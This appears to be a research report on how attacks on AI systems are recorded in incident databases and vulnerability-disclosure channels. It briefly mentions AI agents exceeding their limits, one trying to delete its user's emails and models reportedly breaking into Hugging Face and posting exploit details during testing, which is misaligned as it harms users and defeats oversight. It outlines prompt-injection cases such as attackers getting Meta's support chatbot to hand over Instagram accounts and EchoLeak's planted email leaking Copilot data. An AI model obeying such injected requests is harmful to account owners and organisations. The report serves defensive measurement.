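In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support, including help with password resets, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Attackers found that they could ask the support chatbot to link their own email address to somebody else's Instagram account. They could then reset the password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Reported targets included the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

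The attackers' own videos helped expose the method. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes recordings that had circulated in Telegram groups for several days. Victims told the site they had no way to reach a human at Meta, so the people best placed to alert the company could not easily do so. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, credits 404 Media and TechCrunch with the first reports.

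Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May. In its notice to the state of Maine, the company dated the first hacks to about 17 April and said it had notified at least 20,225 people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* gives 31 May as an approximate incident date and does not include the number of accounts. A recording delay calculated from that date would leave out the six weeks in which the attack went undetected.

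Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, is far more detailed than the AIID entry. It describes the kinds of data exposed and the steps Meta had taken, and says that at most 37 users in the state were affected, since some of the logins may have been legitimate. Meta writes that it disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day after Meta had declared the problem resolved.

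In its letter, Meta also maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the case hardly qualified as an example. He is right by the usual definition, because the attackers made their request directly instead of hiding instructions in material the chatbot was reading. Meta's account may be accurate, but the case still belongs in AI incident records because Meta had given a chatbot a part in account recovery without a working identity check.

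### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was recorded as a vulnerability, with no known victim. Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads a company's messages and documents, leak internal information without the recipient clicking on anything. If the recipient later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background, follow its instructions and send data to the attacker.

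Aim reported the problem privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it publicly in June, in an advisory for CVE-2025-32711. The company rated the flaw critical and said that no customers had been affected, a claim outsiders cannot easily check because Microsoft holds the logs. Customers had no update to install, so without the advisory they might never have known they had been exposed.

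*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites EchoLeak as an isolated "real-world" exploit that confirms production systems are affected. EchoLeak shows that the attack worked on a product companies were using, but not that a criminal ever tried it, so it should be counted as a vulnerability rather than an incident. Other vulnerabilities never get an identifier, partly because some bug bounty programmes exclude many reports of prompt injection.

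### New methods under old labels

The court's account of the Brazilian petition classifies the attack under two standard codes for prompt injection, LLM01 from the security organisation OWASP and AML.T0051 from MITRE ATLAS. The same codes would fit the Morse-code transfer and EchoLeak, although the three attacks used different methods. The petition used white text in a court filing, the Morse-code transfer passed an encoded message between two bots, and EchoLeak used an email that Copilot retrieved later. ATLAS distinguishes direct from indirect injection, but the court's account gives only the general code.

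Suppose a database records 40 prompt injections in each of two consecutive quarters. All 40 in the first quarter use hidden text in documents, but 20 of those in the second pass encoded instructions between agents. The total has not changed, so an analyst who sees only the label "prompt injection" would have no reason to look for a new defence. The technique-to-case delay has the same problem when it is measured by label. Prompt injection has had a real case on record since September 2022, so a variant invented in 2026 would have no delay of its own unless somebody coded it separately.

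The AIID's own groupings are even broader. Atherton places the Brazilian petition, the Grok-linked transfer and the Meta takeovers in one category of 11 cases, alongside ransomware run by a language model and an agent that tried to delete its user's emails. The previous roundup has a narrower category for cybersecurity and adversarial use, with 5 of 109 new records. As Atherton describes them, these five still include both an attack on AI (the alleged copying of Claude's capabilities) and an attack made with AI (spam written by an OpenAI model). Atherton warns that the categories are editorial and do not measure how often incidents happen.

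The labels for people can mislead as well. *Whose Risks Count?* points out that the AIID lists the hackers in the Meta case as "deployers" of the AI system, alongside Meta. The AIID also lists the X user in the Grok-linked case as a deployer. Software that read these fields literally would count the attackers among the organisations responsible for running the systems.

Researchers can also search for attacks instead of waiting for reports. Google looked for known patterns of indirect prompt injection on the public web, using a collection that adds 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reported that Google found some malicious attempts among pranks, search-engine tricks and notices meant to keep AI agents away. On GitHub, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found that hidden text addressed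 to AI mostly came from project owners directing their own agents. Counts of hidden instructions are therefore a poor measure of attacks unless researchers also establish who wrote them and why.

A search for known patterns is best at finding methods that people have already described. Google's sweep also left out social media, so it would have missed the Grok-linked attack, which took place on X. It would also have missed a petition in a court file, an email to a Copilot user and a private chat with Meta's support bot.

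## How public databases turn news reports into incident records

Most public records of AI incidents begin with material published elsewhere, usually a news article. An editor or a language model then decides whether the article describes an incident and whether an existing record covers it. The rules for both decisions vary by database.

For four of the databases, the table uses the sizes that Bieringer and colleagues found in July 2026. Their comparison did not include the AIAAIC Repository. The count of ATLAS case studies is more recent.

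| Database | Entries | Where entries come from | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Over 16,600 | News articles | Incidents and hazards of every kind |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Registered users | AI security only |
| AIID | Over 1,500 | News and other public documents | Harms and near harms of every kind |
| AVID | Over 1,500 | News and research papers | Ethics, security and misuse |
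| ATLAS case studies | 57 | News, research papers and submissions | Attacks on AI systems, real and academic |
| AIAAIC Repository | Not compared | News and public submissions | Incidents and controversies |

AIM is about eleven times as large as the AIID, mainly because software selects its entries, while people select the AIID's. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository as an index of similar public reports, compiled by a different method. Its categories could include algorithms that aren't AI and controversies that involve no harm, so its total would be hard to compare with the AIID's even if both drew on the same articles.

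### Human editors at the AI Incident Database

According to the AI Incident Database (AIID), people built its early collection by searching Google for key words, reading the promising links on the first three pages of results and leaving out anything hypothetical, academic or harmless. Two years after the database's public launch, reports of risks that had not yet caused harm had piled up in the review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that these "issues" did not fit the definition of an incident because that definition requires an event.

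*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. Editors ask whether a specific event occurred, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

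Anyone can submit a case, but the form asks for a source's web address and publication date. A company that wanted to record an attack on its own chatbot would therefore have to publish an account first or wait for someone else to publish one.

An AIID record consists of these sources plus a short summary by an editor. The editor gives the event a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, then names the system's developer, its deployer, the people harmed and the technology involved. None of these fields records the method of attack. A reader can learn that an attacker used prompt injection only if the editor or an attached source mentions it, or if somebody has separately classified the record.

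The AIID lists the Instagram hackers as "deployers" of Meta's chatbot because the manual defines a deployer as anyone who operated the system or intentionally used it in the event. The manual gives attackers as an example.

Several of the exclusions matter for attacks on AI. The AIID normally classes a demonstration without a victim as an issue rather than an incident. The same applies to a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, which would include EchoLeak. The database also excludes service outages unless they have serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care. It would probably not record an attack that took a company's chatbot offline for a day as an incident, although availability is one of the three properties that define AI security.

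An event counts as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. By this standard the Brazilian court petition is a doubtful entry, because the court's own AI tool found the hidden text and blocked it. However, the AIID added that record before the current version of the manual appeared on 1 October 2026, and editors may depart from the rules. Applying the rule strictly would remove many attacks that a company's own defences had stopped, including some of the earliest evidence of what attackers are trying.

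### Automated sorting at the OECD

AIM does most of the same work without an editor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process, but it is undated and names some fairly old OpenAI models, which the OECD may since have replaced.

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events".
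2. AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with a concept such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
3. A small language model reads each event's summary and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
4. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if the summary suggested an incident.
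5. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm and the country, using three articles from different outlets. Outlets that rank higher in their own country take priority.
6. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

AIM's process runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier. This makes it much faster than the AIID, but only once a story reaches the news. Attackers were taking over Instagram accounts for about six weeks before Meta discovered the problem, and AIM could not have recorded the case until journalists wrote about it.

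AIM also adds far more entries than the AIID, which added 148 records from May to July 2026, or 1.6 a day. The OECD puts AIM's average at about 10 a day in one part of its description and 30 in another. AIM has grown from just over 16,600 entries in July to roughly 19,565, which is too fast for 10 a day unless the OECD has also been adding older events.

AIM's speed makes its entries less accurate. It generates a summary when it adds the entry, when journalists usually know least. It collects further articles for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. If an attack makes the news on Monday and the company discloses the number of victims two weeks later, AIM may therefore create two entries, with the number missing from the first. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. A person does not necessarily check the summaries against them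 either, which may be why AIM described the Brazilian court's tool as "misled" when it had blocked the attack.

The AIID handles later information better, because its editors can add new sources to an existing record and revise the summary. But human editors' interests and limits affect which cases they choose. An analyst can check one database against the other, but only partly, because both rely heavily on the press.

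### Collections for security specialists

AVID, the AI Risk Database and the ATLAS case studies are meant mainly for people who need to find or fix weaknesses. All three link to CVE, but AIM and the AIID do not.

Paeth and colleagues describe AVID as a collection of vulnerabilities, inspired by CVE, but Bieringer and colleagues find that it also includes ethical failures and offensive uses of AI. They list its sources as research papers and the media, while *FLARE-AI* describes its cases as user-submitted. Both may be right if users mostly submit cases that somebody has already published. AVID adapted its entry on the VirusTotal files from an ATLAS case study, so adding up the totals of different collections would count events like this one twice.

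The AI Risk Database takes submissions from registered users and has more than 2,000 entries, which Bieringer and colleagues class as reproducible. That label suits weaknesses better than incidents, because an engineer can test whether a model still has a known flaw but can't rerun a past theft to find out who lost money. The number of entries is therefore not a reliable count of attacks.

ATLAS gives the most detail about attack methods. Its case studies link an attack to standard techniques, each with its own code. One group of techniques concerns the attacker's access to the model. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that someone who can only query a public service is in a very different position from someone who holds the model's parameters. AIID records have no field for this distinction.

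Bieringer and colleagues' figure of 31 ATLAS case studies is out of date. Trend Micro, a security company, gave the same figure when it announced a case study of its own. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for November. The highest figure, 57, comes from the training company EC-Council, which also counts 170 techniques. CyberDefenders gives about the same number of techniques for the May 2026 release, so the figure of 57 probably dates from around then. The monthly releases since then may have raised the total.

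The count rose from 33 to 57 in about eight months, but attacks may not have risen at the same rate. The security company HiddenLayer notes that the case studies include real-world and academic examples. MITRE has also made it easier to contribute. Cunningham and Dotter describe new submission forms and thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Siemens and several security firms. They do not say whether any of the 16 contributed an attack on its own systems.

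MITRE has also begun to investigate some cases soon after they become public. Its *OpenClaw Investigation* examined incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act across a user's systems without constant supervision, and matched them to known techniques and defences. The AI security community had reported these incidents. This channel depends less on general news, but someone outside MITRE must still notice an attack and report it.

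ATLAS and the AIID therefore tend to leave out different things. A new attack that researchers demonstrate in a laboratory can become an ATLAS case study, but under the AIID's rules it counts as an issue rather than an incident. The AIID has many more accounts of people who suffered harm, though most don't involve an attack on AI.

### Three months of new records

Atherton placed 11 of the 148 records the AIID added from May to July 2026 under "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". Their titles show that the category is mixed.

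- Three are attacks on an AI system: the Brazilian petition, the takeovers through Meta's support chatbot and the Morse-code transfer from the Grok-linked wallet.
- Three are attacks made with AI: phishing sites allegedly built with Google's Gemini, ransomware run by a language model, and an AI-assisted intrusion into an Amazon cloud environment.
- Three are apparent mistakes. An agent at Meta gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees, another agent tried to delete its user's emails, and an AI-assisted threat report allegedly led to the blocking of a company's web domains.
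- Two happened while companies were testing their own models. OpenAI's models reportedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of an exploit on public websites.

Attacks on AI thus make up 3 of the 11 records and 2% of all 148. None of the other 137 titles clearly describes an attack on AI. Some people would not call the Meta case an attack on the AI itself, and excluding it would lower the count to two. Including the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim's business is AI, would raise the count to four. All three attacks used text written for a chatbot or an AI tool to read. None involved data poisoning, a backdoor or model extraction.

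The previous roundup is no clearer. Its five cybersecurity records include one clear attack on AI, the alleged copying of Claude's capabilities, and a spam campaign that clearly didn't target AI. The other three are harder to classify: malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an autonomous agent's break-in to the database behind the consultancy McKinsey's AI platform, and a case in which somebody got around Claude's safeguards and used the model to help steal Mexican government data. The number of attacks on AI could therefore be anywhere from one to four, so the two batches show no clear trend.

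Atherton warns that the delay between an event and its record "can vary considerably", and some records come from working through older reporting. The list reflects this, with only 56 of its 148 events taking place between May and July 2026. Another 88 happened earlier, including a dozen before 2025, and four have no date.

Recent events can enter the AIID quickly. On 26 July, the US State Department presented an AI-generated map that mislabelled African countries, and the AIID had a record of it by the end of the month. The Hugging Face break-in took at most 20 days to be recorded, but the Cline compromise took more than five months. These cases are too few to establish why, but editors probably find a well-known organisation's public embarrassment more easily than a stolen software credential.

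Kosovo shows how much an editor's choices can affect the totals. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around the country's election, Atherton looked more closely at local coverage and worked backwards through it to find cases the foreign press had missed. At least 15 of the new records concern Kosovo, five times as many as concern attacks on AI.

Fourteen of those 15 Kosovo records are among the 25 on political and civic influence. Without them, the category would have 11 records, compared with 16 in the closest category of the previous roundup. An analyst who compared only the published totals might conclude that political manipulation had risen by more than half. Even the comparison of 11 with 16 is unreliable, because Atherton had been running similar searches of Balkan news during the earlier period.

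### Uncertain dates and harms

Some problems would remain even if the editors had unlimited time. Paeth and colleagues, who have all worked on AI incident records, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and found that many have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is not known exactly when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use. The harm continued for years because some families lost children to foster care. An editor could reasonably count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family.

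Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference for dates. The date of the harmful event comes first, followed by the date of the first known harm in an ongoing episode. If neither is available, editors can use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report, and finally the publication date of the main source. Under this rule, the record of the Meta takeovers should probably be dated mid-April, when Meta says the hacks began, rather than 31 May. Two of the 148 new records are dated 1 January 2020, which may mean that the editor knew the year but not the day.

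Data poisoning would be especially difficult to date. Suppose somebody plants text in March 2025, a developer trains a model on it in September, the model gives its first harmful answer in January 2026, and a newspaper reports the case in July. If the AIID adds a record in August, the recording delay could be 17 months, 11 months, seven months or one month, depending on which date the editor uses. An editor who knows only about the newspaper article would have to use its date, so the least documented attacks would appear to have the shortest delays.

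Harm can be just as hard to establish. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to users who already doubted the result. No particular viewer was clearly harmed, though society may have been. The AIID includes some cases of this kind, but its current rules treat a study as an issue rather than an incident if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events. Microsoft's review of companies that planted instructions in AI assistants' memories might be classed as an issue too, because Microsoft counted the attempts and named no victims. AIM created an entry for it, but an analyst who used only AIID incidents could miss one of the few recent cases of data poisoning outside a laboratory.

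In other cases nobody has the necessary facts. A company's logs may not have captured what the model received, or an attacker may have destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues conclude that a database will have gaps even if the law requires companies to report. One classification scheme for the AIID accounts for this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential". At the time of their review, the scheme covered only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

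### Attacks that make no news

Because public databases rely on news reports, they are more likely to record attacks with visible effects. Journalists can easily report on a chatbot that insults people or a wallet that loses $200,000 in public. When a model misclassifies a few transactions, they have no screenshot to publish and no victim to interview. The company may not know about the problem, and if it does, it has little reason to tell the press.

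Suppose there are 100 conspicuous attacks and 100 quiet ones in a year, and journalists report 30% of the conspicuous attacks but only 1% of the quiet ones. A database that included every reported attack would have 31 records, 30 of them for conspicuous attacks. If quiet attacks then doubled to 200, the total would rise to 32. That change would be easy to miss, particularly in a database whose totals can shift by 15 because an editor took an interest in one country. The percentages are invented, but the same thing happens whenever one kind of attack is much less likely to reach the press.

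AIM's design probably adds to the imbalance. An article about a tampered software package may not receive one of the AI tags, and without one it never reaches the language models. If it is tagged, AIM still prioritizes articles from higher-ranked outlets, which may not be the specialist sites with the technical details.

Trends in coverage are also a poor guide to trends in attacks. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which can happen when journalists write more about AI in general. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides AIM's entries into 14 themes, including cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. The share for cyberattacks could fall in a year when attacks increased, if coverage of child safety grew faster.

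The AIID's editors, Atherton and McGregor, expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations. They tell researchers not to treat a lack of records as evidence that a sector has had no incidents.

First-hand accounts could fill some of the gap, but few public collections use them. Only one of the nine that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed relies on anonymous reports, and it contains 32 entries. Editors could also apply Atherton's Kosovo approach to technical attacks, working backwards from security advisories and specialist blogs. This would probably find more cases like Cline's, but not attacks that companies had not disclosed. Many of the advisories would also describe weaknesses with no known victim, which the AIID would file as issues.

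## What companies report through security channels

Companies can also report weaknesses in their AI products directly, through the channels the software industry built for ordinary bugs. These reports usually contain more technical detail than news articles. But they mainly cover weaknesses rather than attacks, and many AI weaknesses never appear in them.

### From a finding to a public identifier

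The usual process is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes as a 30-year-old practice. A researcher privately tells the vendor about a flaw and allows time for a fix before anyone publishes the details. This process can work for AI, as it did for a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it.

1. A researcher known as joaxcar found that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private "issue", GitLab's name for a discussion of a bug or task.
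2. joaxcar reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies.
3. At this stage, called triage, a vendor's staff check that a flaw is real, decide whether their policy covers it and judge how serious it is.
4. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.
5. The public record, CVE-2024-3303, appeared on 13 February 2025.

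GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces the record, as does CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, which includes the credit to joaxcar. The identifier begins with 2024, so GitLab had probably reserved it by the end of that year, at least 44 days before publication. The full delay may be much longer. The HackerOne report would presumably show how long it was, but readers need permission to open it.

The record also includes CWE-1427, a standard code that CIRCL lists for weaknesses of this type, so an analyst can find the case without having to infer the type from the description. But the record lists exploitation as "none", so it describes a vulnerability with no known victim rather than an incident.

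### Vendors without a channel

Many AI companies have no channel for receiving security reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh studied 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched the web, bug bounty platforms, and the standard file where websites list security contacts. For 96 companies, or 36%, they found no disclosure channel, not even an email address for security reports.

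Across the full sample, 40% of companies paid for valid reports, 16% had a policy but offered no money, and 8% gave little more than a contact address. Companies that develop models did best, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. But companies use them to prepare data and train models, so a missing channel could matter for data poisoning.

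Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies, but the others may still accept reports about AI. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but still fixed one that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. Another 49 companies whose policies didn't mention AI used bounty platforms that let researchers select an AI category when submitting a report. Only seven companies, including Tripadvisor, explicitly refused all AI reports.

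A policy that doesn't mention AI can still discourage researchers, because they don't know whether the vendor will pay for a prompt injection report, ignore it or object to the testing. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered some protection from legal action and 65% promised a response within a stated time, compared with 18% and 31% of those that didn't mention it.

### What vendors accept

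Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies explicitly included or excluded each type of AI flaw. The table shows some of the types.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial inputs | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
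| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Google's policy excludes it on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing it completely may not be feasible. Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that they described by their effect, such as one customer reading another's data. Of the 32 such mentions, 91% were in scope.

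The result for data poisoning looks encouraging but is based on only seven mentions. At most six of the 264 vendors, about 2%, explicitly invited reports of data poisoning. An outsider would probably also struggle to produce a convincing one. A researcher can show that a data source is open to tampering, as Carlini and colleagues did when they bought lapsed domains, but can't normally poison a vendor's training data and wait for the next model.

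Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for the product, and five excluded problems their staff couldn't reproduce. Four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch the problem.

Attacks on language models are especially hard to reproduce because the models' output is usually partly random. Suppose a prompt injection works on one attempt in ten. An employee who tries it five times has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing it work, and may close the report. An attacker who sends the same text to 100 users is still almost certain to succeed at least once.

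Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability can be expensive. In late 2023, the developers of Ray, a software framework that spreads AI workloads over many computers, fixed several newly found vulnerabilities. Security scans left out one remaining problem, a missing authorisation check, because of a dispute over whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) report in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that unknown attackers used the gap for seven months to steal information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. They cite an estimate of almost $1 billion for the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time.

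The missing check was an ordinary software flaw in AI infrastructure, so the case provides little evidence about poisoning or adversarial inputs. But it shows that attackers can exploit a flaw even if the vendor doesn't consider it a vulnerability. The CVE system still has trouble handling such disagreements. At an October 2025 meeting, some members of its board wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred records that present both sides, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

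The lack of a patch is a weaker reason to refuse a report. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes patching a flaw from mitigation, which makes exploitation rarer or less harmful but leaves the flaw in place. A company that can't stop its AI assistant from obeying hidden instructions can still require approval before the assistant sends email. If the company accepts only reports of flaws it can patch, it may never learn that it needs such a safeguard.

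OpenAI argued that model safety problems don't fit well in bug bounty programs because the company can't fix them directly. It was one of eight vendors that directed such reports to a separate form or address and offered no reward for them. These reports may well lead to better models, but they don't normally become public advisories.

### Flaws in a supplier's model

The company that receives a report may not control the part that failed. For example, a researcher might find that a bank's chatbot follows instructions hidden in uploaded documents. The bank built the chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. The bank could limit what the chatbot can do, and the developer could train the model to resist such instructions. Each could reasonably tell the researcher to contact the other, and the researcher may not know which model the bank uses.

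Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward security reports to the AI services they depend on or tell researchers which services those are. Forwarding is probably safer, because if a bank fixes only its own chatbot, other companies that use the same model may remain exposed.

### When the policies changed

Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor declared such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023, even though extraction threatens vendors' own intellectual property. The subject was not obscure, since papers on extraction and a related class of attack made up a quarter of the AI security articles in the study's academic sample from 2020 to 2024.

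Piao and colleagues say vendors reacted faster to prompt injection, but their main example is doubtful. They say Asana, a project management software company, published a "Special note on prompt injection" in 2020, dating it to March in one place and June in another. Willison did not coin the term until September 2022. The study relied partly on archived web pages, so the date may belong to a version of the page from before the company added the note.

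The broader finding probably holds without Asana. Seven companies made AI-related changes to their policies in 2023 and at least 20 did so in 2024, soon after prompt injection became widely known. Those two years accounted for 70% of the mentions of AI in the policies, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the academic articles in the study.

A vendor that changed its policy late may already have been accepting reports under its general terms, running a private bounty programme or testing its own models. The seven years for model extraction are therefore the time vendors took to invite reports publicly, and they may have accepted one sooner.

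Policies and incident records also focus on different problems. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in the AIID to vendors in their sample and found that 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such content. Matching vendors' disclosures with public incidents would therefore produce few pairs, even if both sets of records were complete.

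### Whether CVE suits AI flaws

For a long time, flaws in AI models rarely appeared in the CVE system. In 2019, the CERT Coordination Center published a note on a way to get malicious files past Cylance's antivirus model, but the flaw did not receive a CVE identifier, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* found only one CVE entry about a machine-learning model as of September 2022. The entry concerned Proofpoint's email filter. An attacker could build a copy of the filter by querying it, then use the copy to work out how to get spam past the original.

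In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) asked what would happen if flaws in AI and machine learning systems routinely received identifiers. They saw no clear line of communication between the academics who found weaknesses in algorithms and the people who ran systems built on them. Shared identifiers might give both groups a way to refer to the same problem.

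*Mind the Gap*, a companion paper by Bieringer and colleagues, argues that CVE entries are a poor fit for AI models. A typical entry describes a mistake in particular versions of a program, which the vendor can fix in the next one. But nearly every model is vulnerable to adversarial inputs in some form, so an entry for each model would add little to what engineers already know. Attackers can also produce a practically unlimited number of these inputs, and blocking one may not block others.

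The cause can also be hard to establish. A model may misbehave because of poisoned data, poor data or a flaw inherited from another model, and sometimes nobody can prove which. Even when the cause is clear, how serious the problem is depends on how the model is used. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that confuses red with green, which could be disastrous in a self-driving car but matters much less at a supermarket checkout. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) similarly argues against relying on CVE, which it says was designed for static flaws in code.

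Others reply that a flaw can be described by the security property it breaks. If a chatbot reveals a customer's records, it has violated confidentiality, whether the attacker used a malicious database query or a paragraph of English. The vendor needs to fix the leak in either case. The policies in Piao and colleagues' study fit this view, since vendors most readily accepted flaws described in these terms.

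Recent practice supports the reply, at least for applications. Pustozerova and colleagues list four AI agent flaws with CVE identifiers, including EchoLeak and a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant. At least three of the four are in products from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. Piao and colleagues include Microsoft among the nine vendors they consider most supportive of AI reports, so the list may partly reflect which companies are willing to publish.

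The CVE Program has found it hard to decide which AI problems should get an identifier. In January 2025 it reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of members of its AI working group on the question (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a guide that covered prompt injection, among other problems, and stressed that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly holds that when loading a model runs malicious code, any identifier belongs to the software framework rather than the model's parameters.

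That works well for EchoLeak, where Microsoft could change how Copilot handled an email. A backdoor planted through poisoned data is harder to address, because the application may be working as its developers intended. NVIDIA itself asks when a poisoned model might warrant an identifier. An entry could refer to a downloadable model by its name and version. But a developer can change a hosted model without giving customers a new version number, so an entry for it might soon be out of date.

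The objection is therefore strongest for data poisoning and adversarial inputs, and fairly weak for prompt injection in a particular product. Judging by the Proofpoint entry, even model extraction can fit when it has a specific consequence. Part of the gap may come from habit rather than the technology.

Even with better coverage, CVE entries wouldn't reliably show researchers which attacks occur, because a vulnerability can be listed without anyone having exploited it. Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI security reports should instead show which weaknesses attackers exploit. They suggest that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would be less of a burden than disclosing each one separately and would give vendors time to adapt. Batching would also delay disclosure. If a company shared batches every three months, an input it caught just after one release would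 stay private for almost that long.

AI-related CVE entries also need to be sorted by type before they are counted, because otherwise a bug in a tool for loading models would count the same as an attack on the model. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) separates entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those that involve adversarial attacks.

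The system has little spare capacity. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives an average of 174 new entries a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. Participants at a July meeting said their vulnerability workloads had increased sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of software. AI companies may soon take a larger part in the programme, but much of what they report will probably be flaws their models have found in other people's software, not flaws in the models.

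### Reports that few people see

Some companies may report in confidence attacks that they would never announce. In September 2024, MITRE opened a channel for such reports called AI Incident Sharing. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system in use, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing the report to a group of trusted organisations. MITRE (2024) compares the scheme to one it runs for aviation safety, and says that organisations submitting incidents will be considered for membership of the group.

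More than 15 companies worked on the wider project, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and HCA Healthcare. MITRE's Christina Liaghati said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) that the form has few required fields, to make reporting easier. This probably brings in more reports, but they may lack the details an analyst needs to compare two attacks. The form follows a common standard for exchanging threat information, so members' security software should at least be able to read the reports.

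It is hard to judge how well the scheme works. Cunningham and Dotter's May 2026 account of the wider project gives the number of new techniques and case studies in ATLAS, but not the number of incidents that companies have submitted. The launch announcement doesn't give that number either. Outsiders can't tell how many reports members have received, or how many concerned attacks on AI rather than accidents.

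Confidential sharing appears to have remained limited. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed another system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, said at the time that there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI failures confidentially (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). SAFE's supporters had a reason to emphasise the gap, but the claim would have been odd if most large companies were already using MITRE's channel, which had been open for almost two years.

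SAFE would also collect near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that these would be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails doesn't make the news. Such a case often has no patch or vulnerability identifier, so the CVE system wouldn't record it.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems and, if so, how many times, but it asked them to describe only the most severe case. A company with four incidents would therefore have described one of them, and no company could report an attack that nobody had noticed.

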